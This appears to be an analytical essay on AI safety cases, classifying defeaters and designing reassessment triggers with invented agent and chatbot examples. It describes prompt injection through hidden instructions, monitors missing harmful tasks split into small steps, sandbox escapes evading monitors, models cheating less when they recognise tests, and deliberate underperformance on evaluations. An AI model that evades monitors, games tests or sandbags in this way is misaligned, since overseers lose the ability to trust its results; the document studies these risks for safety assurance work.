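# When an incident should reopen an AI safety argument: linking field events to the claims they could defeat

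## Safety cases, defeaters and reassessment triggers

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases before big decisions, such as whether to put a system into service, and a reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. The practice spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before that, a manufacturer mostly had to show that its product followed a list of design rules, and critics objected that the rules gave manufacturers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

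The people who write a safety case can only use what they know at the time. A field event is something that someone observes after the company has accepted the safety case, such as an accident, a complaint, a research finding or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). Some field events, but not most, show that part of the argument is wrong. A reassessment trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges someone to re-examine part of the safety case when an event meets it.

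### A small example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, fix bugs in its software. The company is invented, and so is its safety case, which is far shorter than a real one:

- Top claim: the agent will not do serious damage outside its own workspace.
- Containment claim: the agent cannot reach any machine outside its sandbox, a walled-off computer set aside for it. Evidence: testers spent two weeks trying to get the agent out and failed.
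- Monitoring claim: if the agent tries something harmful, a program that reads its actions will alert staff in time to stop it. Evidence: testers planted 200 harmful actions and the monitor flagged 194.
- Assumption: only employees write the text that the agent reads.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the argument needs. The containment and monitoring claims together support the top claim: the sandbox should contain the agent, and if it doesn't, staff should catch the agent before it does much. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving it. The company made an assumption about who writes the text the agent reads and never checked it, so the testers never tried giving the agent hostile text from a stranger.

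### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. There are three kinds, and all of them could arise for the bug-fixing agent within a month.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. Suppose the logs show that an agent, while looking for a missing piece of code, fetched it from a company server outside the sandbox. The containment claim is then false, even though the file was harmless and the agent was only doing its job. The top claim now rests on monitoring alone, so reviewers should check whether the monitor flagged the fetch.

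An undermining defeater is a reason to think a piece of evidence or an assumption is false. For example, a customer sends a bug report with hidden instructions telling the agent to email out passwords. The company's software passes the report straight to the agent, which ignores the instructions. The agent has now read text written by a stranger, so the assumption is false, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and both lower claims may still be true. The test results hold only for the company's earlier situation.

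An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if true, does not support the claim. For example, a university group publishes a finding that agents of this type can split a harmful task into many small, innocent-looking steps, and that monitors which read one action at a time miss most of them. The monitor did flag 194 of the 200 planted actions, but all 200 were single steps, so the company has lost most of its reason to believe the monitoring claim.

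Whether a finding undermines or undercuts the argument depends on which assumptions the safety case states. If it had listed "harmful actions come in single steps" as an assumption, the university's finding would have undermined that assumption, and any reader could have seen the connection. Because the assumption was left unstated, someone has to work out that the argument depended on it.

These terms come from epistemology, the study of knowledge. In the 1950s the philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that if something looks red to you, you may presume that it is red, unless you learn something that undermines the presumption, such as that all the light in the room is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes how John Pollock developed this into a theory from 1967 onwards. Pollock distinguished rebutting reasons, which support the opposite of a conclusion,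 from undercutting reasons, which cast doubt on whether the usual link between premises and conclusion holds in the case at hand. The red light is an undercutting reason because it means that looking red is no longer good evidence of being red, but it gives you no reason to think the thing is green.

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied the idea to safety arguments for software, using Pollock's two kinds of defeater plus the undermining defeater. They took from Francis Bacon the principle that confidence in a claim should grow only as people find reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. On this view, a passed test adds no confidence until someone can say which doubt it removes. Their worked example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence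 is a log with no user errors. The log could be inaccurate, which would undermine it. It could also be accurate but cover too few trials, untypical users or untypical conditions, each of which would undercut it. They eliminate four of six doubts and write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six". They call this a Baconian probability, which counts the doubts removed and does not estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The two remaining doubts are whether the users and the conditions were typical, and field use is good at settling both. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls an argument built this way an eliminative argument, and the method is now called eliminative argumentation.

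### From an event to a decision

Four steps separate the customer's bug report from any action by the company. Someone has to notice the hidden instructions, and someone has to judge whether they bear on anything in the safety case. If they do, the company reopens the affected claim, meaning it stops treating the claim as settled and looks again at the evidence and at whatever else depends on that claim. Someone then decides what to do about the agent, such as switching it off, restricting it or leaving it running.

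It is easy to confuse deciding how to respond to an incident with checking whether it defeats a claim in the safety case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a hypothetical response team dealing with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) that someone has posted on social media. The team looks at the safety case and decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough. That is a reasonable use of a safety case, but it goes almost directly from noticing the jailbreak to deciding what to do. The team could correctly conclude that the safeguards are good enough for now, yet leave in place a claim that the jailbreak has just shown to be false, and somebody else could rely on that claim six months later.

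Reopening a claim is a separate decision from what to do about the system. A company can take an agent offline within the hour without opening the safety case, and it can re-examine a claim while the agent keeps working. If everyone at the company believes that reopening a claim means a shutdown, they will be very slow to reopen one.

Reassessment triggers govern how to judge an incident and when to reopen the safety argument. Noticing incidents depends on logs, monitoring and people who report them. Deciding what to do about the system requires weighing matters that a safety case leaves out, such as what users lose when the service stops.

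Judging an incident requires understanding the safety argument well enough to see how the event affects it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this understanding is declining, because release schedules leave less time for scrutiny and AI tools can now produce a coherent-looking safety case that no human has properly understood. They propose that decision-makers show that they can explain, reason from, challenge and revise the argument, and use it to make predictions. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is not yet known whether the tests would identify people who can judge an incident.

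### The two errors, and three bases for a trigger

A trigger can fail by missing a defeated claim. People then keep relying on something false, and the potential harm tends to grow. If the company never reopens the containment claim after the stray fetch, it may give the agent access to customer records in the spring on the grounds that the agent can't get out of its sandbox. This could lead to an accident of a kind the safety case had ruled out.

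The other error is to reopen a sound claim. Testers repeat two weeks of work and get the same answer, which delays a release. If this happens often, staff may start treating each review as a formality, or stop reporting odd events because every report means a review. Staff can easily see when a review was needless, but a missed defeater stays hidden until something breaks, so a company that adjusts its triggers in response to complaints will probably miss more defeaters.

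If a review reliably finds the fault, it is worth doing whenever *p* × *M* is greater than *R*, where *p* is the probability that an event has defeated a claim, *M* is the cost of leaving a defeated claim in place, and *R* is the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs $50,000 and a missed defeater costs $5 million, the company should reopen the claim whenever the probability that it has been defeated is above 1%.

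This sum stops being useful for the worst outcomes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term in an ordinary risk assessment would look infinite. If *M* is infinite, every passing doubt justifies a review. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and stop only when they judge that no further doubt is credible. British safety regulation deals with a similar problem through the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A trigger needs a similar stopping point, and somebody has to choose it before the event, while there is no pressure to choose a convenient one.

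A trigger can be based on how much harm the event caused or could have caused (a severity threshold), whether the event falls outside what the safety documents already describe (a novelty threshold), or whether it gives a reason to doubt a particular claim, assumption or piece of evidence in the argument. For the bug report with hidden instructions, a company using a severity threshold would ask what would have happened if the passwords had gone out. With a novelty threshold, it would check whether the safety case mentions hidden instructions. With a trigger based on the argument, it would look for the statement that the event contradicts.

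Authors can write the last kind in advance, for instance by tying a measured quantity to a claim and setting a limit for it (a safety performance indicator). Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model includes a simple trigger. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a stated amount of further training, and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance.

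### How far AI developers use safety cases

In 2024, safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) were mostly still planned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* listed two developers that had written something like them into their policies for future models. Anthropic had sketched a requirement for "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind had a level of protection that called for a safety case validated by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the thing under review. Both commitments were part of safety frameworks, which are company-wide risk policies, whereas a safety case covers one system.

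By 2026 developers were publishing documents with much of the right structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings as eight numbered claims, two of them with sub-claims. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is an undercutting defeater that the company has named in advance. If models recognise tests, the results can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what a model does when it thinks the situation is real.

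On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had already acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, or even how to word the top claim.

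Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They could do so partly because Google DeepMind had published an argument in 2025 about scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) that could serve as a component of the firm's safety case. They report that developers generally do not give customers such components. A customer who hears about an incident with the underlying model therefore usually has no list of the developer's claims to check it against.

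The sharpest criticism of all this work comes from Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a long-standing centre of safety-case research. They argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers abandon the methods that produced the record, as they think has largely happened. In established practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Most of the AI literature instead describes an argument made at release, that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers would not accept test flights without a crash as sufficient evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues also find the risk management underneath AI safety cases thin. They ask how a fault should be treated when it does less harm, if a hazard counts only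 when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

Part of this is already dated. They mainly criticize research papers and company policies from 2024 and 2025, and the Anthropic policy they cite is the 2024 version. OpenAI's guidelines cover training, well before release, and Anthropic's report covers the use of models inside the company. The tradition they defend also has little hard evidence behind it. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

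The complaint about what happens after release has held up better, and so has a more technical one. In a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" supported by evidence with no argument in between. The gap matters because an undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. If the safety case doesn't state that step, a reviewer has nothing to compare a new incident report with.

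## How the form of a claim determines which events defeat it

Suppose one user persuades a company's public chatbot to write working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user attacks a dental clinic with it, and the police trace the code back to the chatbot. The wording of the company's claims determines how much of its safety case this incident defeats. The table shows five forms a claim can take, with an invented example of each.

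| Form | Example | After the attack on the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Users cannot get working ransomware from the chatbot. | False |
| Rate | Users get working ransomware at most once in 10 million conversations. | No longer supported, but not shown to be false |
| Comparative | The chatbot adds little to what criminals can already get elsewhere. | Probably unaffected |
| Conditional | Users cannot get working ransomware provided that the output filter is running. | False if the filter was running, otherwise unaffected |
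| Process | Our testers would have found any prompt that produces working ransomware. | False if the prompt already worked when they tested |

The clinic suffers the same harm in all five rows, so a severity threshold would treat them alike. Only a rebutting defeater makes a claim false. With the other two kinds, the claim may well be true, but the company can't rely on it for now.

### Universal claims

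One counterexample makes a universal claim false, even if the company can point to millions of harmless conversations. The company can replace the claim with a weaker one, but someone then has to check whether the rest of the argument still works.

Many events are not counterexamples to the claim. If the company learns that its testers wrote to the chatbot only in English, it has less support for the claim, which may still be true. If a user gets ransomware that doesn't run, the event does not contradict the claim, but a sensible reviewer would ask how close the code came to working. Bad medical advice from the same chatbot has no bearing on the claim.

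Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the stealthiest humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found two counterexamples in past incidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither company's staff needed stealth to cause this harm, because they had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary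 controls failed.

CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples, because Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' review counted a financial loss as severe only above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. DeepMind could also reply that it meant oversight at Google, where neither accident happened. It would then need evidence about Google's oversight, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. Both accidents were public before DeepMind wrote the premise, so defeating it required only a search of past incidents.

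Universal claims are also hard to support. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim the argument needs, which is that the model lacks such stealth in real use. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues write that arguments from inability will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

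### Rate claims

A rate claim allows for some events, so a single one doesn't make it false. Suppose the company claims at most 1 ransomware event in 10 million conversations and has recorded none in 30 million. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* uses with no events. This is because, if the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* uses is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Here the bound is 3 in 30 million, or 1 in 10 million, so the record barely supports the claim.

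*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, explains that 95% confidence in an upper bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a record with no harm would be at most 5%. A product that has harmed no one in 300 uses has an upper bound of 1 in 100, but its true rate could be zero.

| Events in 30 million conversations | 95% upper bound, per 10 million | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million |
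|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 58% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 8% |
| 7 | 4.4 | 3% |

The attack on the clinic raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10 million, so the record no longer supports the claim. It doesn't contradict the claim either, because at a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million the company should expect three events by now, and it has had one. The record would contradict the claim only at seven events, when luck becomes an implausible explanation by the usual 5% standard. But a safety case needs supported claims, so the company should reopen the claim at the first event.

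The company could support the claim again after about 17 million more conversations without a second event. It could also have left a margin by waiting for 60 million conversations without an event before making the claim. The first event would then have raised the bound only to 0.8 in 10 million, which is still within the limit.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior opinion about the rate and updates it using the record, makes the change look more gradual. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a version that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. With that prior, the company would be 95% confident in its claim before the attack, 80% after it, and about 1% after seven such events.

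The unit of a rate claim matters as much as the number. A rate claim over one short period is nearly as easy for a single event to defeat as a universal claim. The fictional robotics firm in Barrett and colleagues' trial, for example, claims a probability below 1 in 10,000 that its coding agent will cause unacceptable harm over the next three months. One such harm in that period would be strong evidence against the claim, because if the claim were true, the firm had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. But each quarter counts as only one trial, so by the rule of three the firm would need 30,000 quarters without such harm, or 7,500 years, before its own record could support the claim.

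This arithmetic assumes that events are independent and that every use carries the same small chance of one. Misuse often breaks both assumptions. If the user who attacked the clinic posts the prompt on a forum and fifty people copy it that week, the company has 51 events from one flaw. Counting all 51 would contradict the claim, but treating them as one event would only remove its support. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle clustering by using a separate probability that software fails again immediately after a failure. That helps with clusters, but a chatbot's users also change. Thirty million conversations about recipes and homework contain few attempts to get ransomware, so the clean record partly reflected who was using the chatbot. Once a working prompt is public, the old rate may be a poor guide to the new one, and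 the first event can matter more than the table suggests.

### Comparative claims

A comparative claim is about the difference between the risk with the chatbot and the risk without it. The attack on the clinic gives the company information only about the risk with the chatbot. If criminals can already buy a kit that does the same job, the chatbot added little risk and the claim still holds.

Evidence would contradict the claim if it showed that the chatbot makes a real difference. A trial could do this if novices using the chatbot built working ransomware while novices using everything else on the market failed. A police report that this attacker had tried other tools for months without success would weaken the claim, but it covers only one person's history. The company could also find that its original comparison was poor, for instance because the control group had a search engine but no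 rival chatbots. That comparison may have exaggerated what the chatbot adds, so correcting it could strengthen the claim.

Another company can defeat a comparative claim even if no incident occurs. Suppose our company left its chatbot's coding ability unrestricted because a rival's free chatbot would write the same malicious code, and the rival then stops its chatbot from doing so. Our company's product, users and test results haven't changed, but its chatbot is now the easiest place to get ransomware, so the claim is false. The company's own incident reports would not have alerted it to this, so a trigger for this claim has to include someone watching the rival. A baseline of models that people have already downloaded is more stable, because their makers can't recall the copies.

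Comparative claims can also support each other. If two companies each point to the other's chatbot, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. Together, the two claims excuse a risk that neither company would have been allowed to create alone. One solution is to use a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do without any AI chatbot. The claim then no longer depends on what rivals do and is much easier to defeat.

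### Conditional claims

"Safe provided that Y" contains two claims, that the system is safe when Y holds and that Y does hold. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot is safe provided that its output filter is running, and the chatbot then writes ransomware. If the filter was running, the first claim is false. If the filter was down, the second claim is false and the incident doesn't bear on the first. The company could then correctly say that nobody has disproved its claim as worded, but customers were using a system that the claim didn't cover.

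When a safety claim depends on a condition, the failure of that condition should reopen the argument, whether or not any harm follows. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests that a single outside partner had built. Claude, the company's model, was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Claude was running without the cyber safeguards of the released models, which is standard in such tests but sensible only if they are sealed off. Any claim that these tests were safe because they were offline failed as soon as the connection opened, before Claude did anything with it.

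Some safety claims depend on conditions they don't state. DeepMind presented its scheming argument as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it was a control argument, because it relied on oversight inside Google. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight, so for the customer the condition may be false from the day of purchase. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to copy the railway industry, where the maker of a component supplies "safety application conditions", a list of the assumptions under which its safety claim holds and of what the buyer has to do. A customer can use such a list to check each condition and see which events would make one false.

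### Claims about the process

A process claim, such as "our testers would have found any prompt that produces working ransomware", is about the developer's own methods. The attack contradicts this claim if the prompt would have worked on the version the testers had. If the attacker used a trick that nobody had thought of at the time, the testers did their job, but the developer should now doubt that their results are current. If the developer had claimed only that its testers find nine in ten such prompts, one miss would be unsurprising.

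It also matters who discovered the attack. The attack defeats the universal claim about ransomware either way, but it supports a claim about monitoring if the company's monitoring flagged the conversation within the hour. If the company first heard of the attack from the police, its monitoring missed it.

Failures of process claims tend to spread, because other claims rest on the same methods. Suppose the company discovers that its monitoring catches only half of all ransomware conversations. Its 30 million clean conversations then count as only 15 million, and the upper bound on the rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10 million. The rate claim has lost its support even though no new event has occurred. In medicine, where this problem is well known, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any study that reports no side effects: how thorough were the methods for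 detecting them, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? The rule of three addresses only the second question.

A developer can test its detection methods on known cases. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked a monitor that detects cheating against examples they had identified by hand, and they still treat its counts as lower bounds. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched its records for others. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from one partner's tests and may resemble each other more than they resemble any other incidents in the records.

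A new model can make a process claim out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But a developer who had shown that a similar monitor catches most escapes by last year's models would still need to show it again for the new one.

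### When the model recognises the test

Much of the evidence for these claims comes from tests, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Anthropic's August risk report listed this undercutting defeater as a limitation. It removes much of the support for a universal claim that rests on clean tests, even though nothing has gone wrong in the field.

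When a model recognises that it is being tested, how much support a safety claim loses depends on whether that recognition changes what the model does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a sense of being tested shaped a real choice by the model, compared with 36% or less for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way those choices moved, or how far.

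In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post covers a couple of days' work on one setup, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect were general, a developer whose tests were obviously tests would underestimate cheating about fivefold. The underestimate could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line.

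Evaluators can measure recognition alongside behaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

Test recognition casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, but that suspicion doesn't excuse bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had attacked real people during a test, and found that it frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So when a developer learns that its model recognises tests, it should reopen the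 claims that depend on good results, but it has no grounds for dismissing the failures it has already found.

### Sorting defeaters by the part they attack

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for the robotics firm's safety case and sort them by the part of the argument each one attacks.

| Part of the argument | Defeaters | An example | Severity of the example |
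|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the agent isn't capable of harmful scheming | 11 | The agent may recognise tests and adjust its behaviour. | High for this part, inapplicable to control |
| Control: safeguards would stop the agent anyway | 4 | The agent may act faster than the people overseeing it can respond. | High |
| Structure: the top claim and how the case fits together | 3 | Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target. | Moderate |

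Each entry also has a status. One defeater no longer matters much, because the firm replaced the assumption it challenged with stricter safeguards. The other seventeen are still unresolved in some form, which the paper treats as work to do, not as proof that the case will fail. One of them may never go away, and more evidence would not settle it, because the longer employees work with the agent, the more their behaviour may change in ways nobody can foresee.

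The eleven defeaters of the inability part are poor evidence that universal claims are more fragile than other claims. The firm inherited this part of its case from DeepMind, and both DeepMind and outside reviewers had already searched it for defeaters. The control part was new, and the firm hadn't yet gathered the evidence for it.

The entry on test recognition is the most useful because it shows how a single finding can seriously weaken one part of a safety case without affecting another. The firm plans to test its safeguards by planting harmful code and counting how much of it they catch. The agent's beliefs about being tested don't affect that count.

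"Inapplicable" is probably too generous, though. In AISI's sandbox experiment, models played the attacker, and a model that detects such a test could deliberately underperform, making the safeguards look strong. The firm also has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to publish capability tests to inform that decision, but a model could underperform on those too.

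### Can a developer choose claims that nothing defeats?

A developer could protect itself by wording its claims vaguely or weakly. Weakness is the less serious problem because anyone can work out what a weak claim allows. Suppose our company claims at most one ransomware event in 100,000 conversations. Few events would contradict that, but it would allow 300 attacks in 30 million conversations, so the claim no longer supports the conclusion that the chatbot is safe to offer.

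A narrow claim has a similar drawback. If DeepMind claimed only that its model doesn't show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, hardly any field event could defeat the claim, because field events happen outside those tasks. The argument would then need a separate step to show that results on those tasks apply to real use, and critics would challenge that step.

Vagueness does more harm because its drawbacks are less visible. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in its scheming argument, and it had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. It could therefore respond to the CrowdStrike example by saying that $2 billion isn't severe harm. The external reviewers had to supply their own definition before they could review the case.

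Authors should have to name in advance an event that would defeat each claim. If they can't think of one, the claim should not count as support. The reviewers similarly conclude that the safety case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since DeepMind is working to give its models several of the abilities that the argument relies on them lacking. Barrett and colleagues go further and record an undefined term as itself a defeater, because it lets people design or interpret tests to reach the conclusion they want. They rate the problem as moderate, since a definition would fix it. Their fictional firm replaced "severe harm" with a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

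This defence needs a reviewer who can send the safety case back. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case spent about four person-months on it, had little contact with the company, and couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model. The reviewers found so many faults partly because DeepMind had been unusually explicit, and they worry that published criticism will discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. As long as publishing is voluntary, a developer that writes vague claims will probably have an easier time than one that writes claims an incident could defeat.

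## Triggers written into the argument: a dynamic safety case for cyber risk

Once a safety case specifies an event that would defeat one of its claims, a computer can monitor for that event. A dynamic safety case connects claims to live measurements, so staff can see which claims need another look when a measurement changes. The idea responds to an old complaint. Feakins and colleagues recall that in 2008 Kelly criticised "safety case shelf-ware", documents that a company writes and then leaves on the shelf. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015, before anyone applied it to language models.

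*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a management system that would partly automate the revision of a safety case, and demonstrated it on an argument about cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two parts. Checkable safety arguments record what each claim depends on in a form that a computer can follow, and the computer uses safety performance indicators to detect when something has changed.

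### From a measurement to a review

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), published a month before that proposal, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add much risk. The developer starts with the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. In one such route, a person without hacking skills uses the model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up. To do this, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag exercises, where it must find a string of text hidden in a target system.

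Suppose a company releases a small model on the strength of this argument. (The company and its numbers are invented.) Its test has 100 exercises. Apprentices with only a search engine solve 40 of them, and the model solved 22. Each claim below supports the one above it:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model does not make known kinds of attack easier.
3. The model cannot make a non-expert as good as an apprentice at finding security flaws.
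4. The model does worse than an apprentice on the exercises, even with the best available tools.

Five months later, researchers outside the company publish a free program that lets a model run security tools and try again after an error. The company repeats its test with this program, and the model solves 36 exercises, above the company's limit of 32. The system therefore flags claim 4 and the three claims that rest on it. It also flags the assumption that the company's testers had got the best out of the model, since the model did far better with the outside program. The same testers measured how well the model writes phishing emails, so that result needs checking too. The claim that the exercises resemble real attacks can stay as it is.

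A person now has to review the flagged claims. If the reviewer finds that the program fails on real infrastructure, claim 3 may still hold, but it will need better evidence. If the company adds safeguards that stop people from using the model to hack, it has switched from an inability argument to a control argument, which needs evidence about the safeguards.

The computer can find the affected claims only because someone recorded the connections. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that finds affected claims for ordinary software. Its inputs are a model of the system, the safety case, a map linking the two, and a record of what has changed. It marks each element of the safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. The algorithm does not check whether any claim is true, and it can't follow a connection missing from the map.

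### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It defines a safety performance indicator as "a metric supported by evidence" that is compared with a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case". Whether the claim stands depends on which side of the threshold the measurement falls.

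An ordinary performance metric has no such link to a claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with how often the car crashes. A jerky ride therefore need not put any safety claim in doubt. A company selling a model to security professionals might advertise its high score on hacking exercises, but the same score becomes a safety performance indicator when a safety case contains a claim that depends on the score staying low.

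Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but can also be false when the indicator does not. Whether crossing the threshold shows the claim to be false depends on where the threshold is set. If our company had set its limit at the apprentices' 40, a higher score would contradict claim 4. With a limit of 32, which leaves a margin for luck, a breach means only that the claim has lost its support.

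Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators give warning before serious harm, for example when a car's fail-safe keeps switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not let a manufacturer rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the risk predicted by leading indicators with what then happened, and recalibrating the indicators. In the cyber case, the exercise score is a leading indicator, and a count of attacks that police have traced to the model is a lagging one.

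### One complete trigger

An indicator says when a claim is in trouble. A trigger also has to say who must do something about it, and by when. Here is a complete one for claim 4:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does worse than an apprentice on the 100 exercises, even with the best available tools. |
| Assumption | Our testers get at least as much out of the model as any outsider can. |
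| Observable event | A result from our monthly retest with the best public tools, or a credible result that outsiders publish. |
| Threshold | The model solves 32 or more exercises. |
| Owner | The head of security testing, who can reopen the claim without asking the product team. |
| Deadline | Notify the owner within 1 day and finish the review within 5 more. If the claim is false or the review is unfinished, take the model offline within 1 further day. |

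The threshold allows for chance. A model whose true success rate was 40%, the same as an apprentice's, would solve 31 or fewer exercises only about 4% of the time, and 32 or fewer about 6% of the time. So at 32, the company can no longer be 95% confident that its model is worse than an apprentice. This calculation treats the apprentices' 40% as exact, and a company that had tested only a few apprentices would need a wider margin.

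The assumption needs separate monitoring. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards and developer forums to see what tools other people use. They add that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so the company should also choose a cautious threshold.

The deadlines come from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which extends the cyber template with hypothetical figures. It allows 1 day to detect a new kind of attack, 5 to revise the safety case and 1 to take the model offline. The total of 7 days matters because another claim in the example is that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. Deriving a deadline from how fast harm builds up is sensible, but any delay between these steps would take the total past 7 days, and the $1 billion figure leaves out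 damage done before anyone detects the attack.

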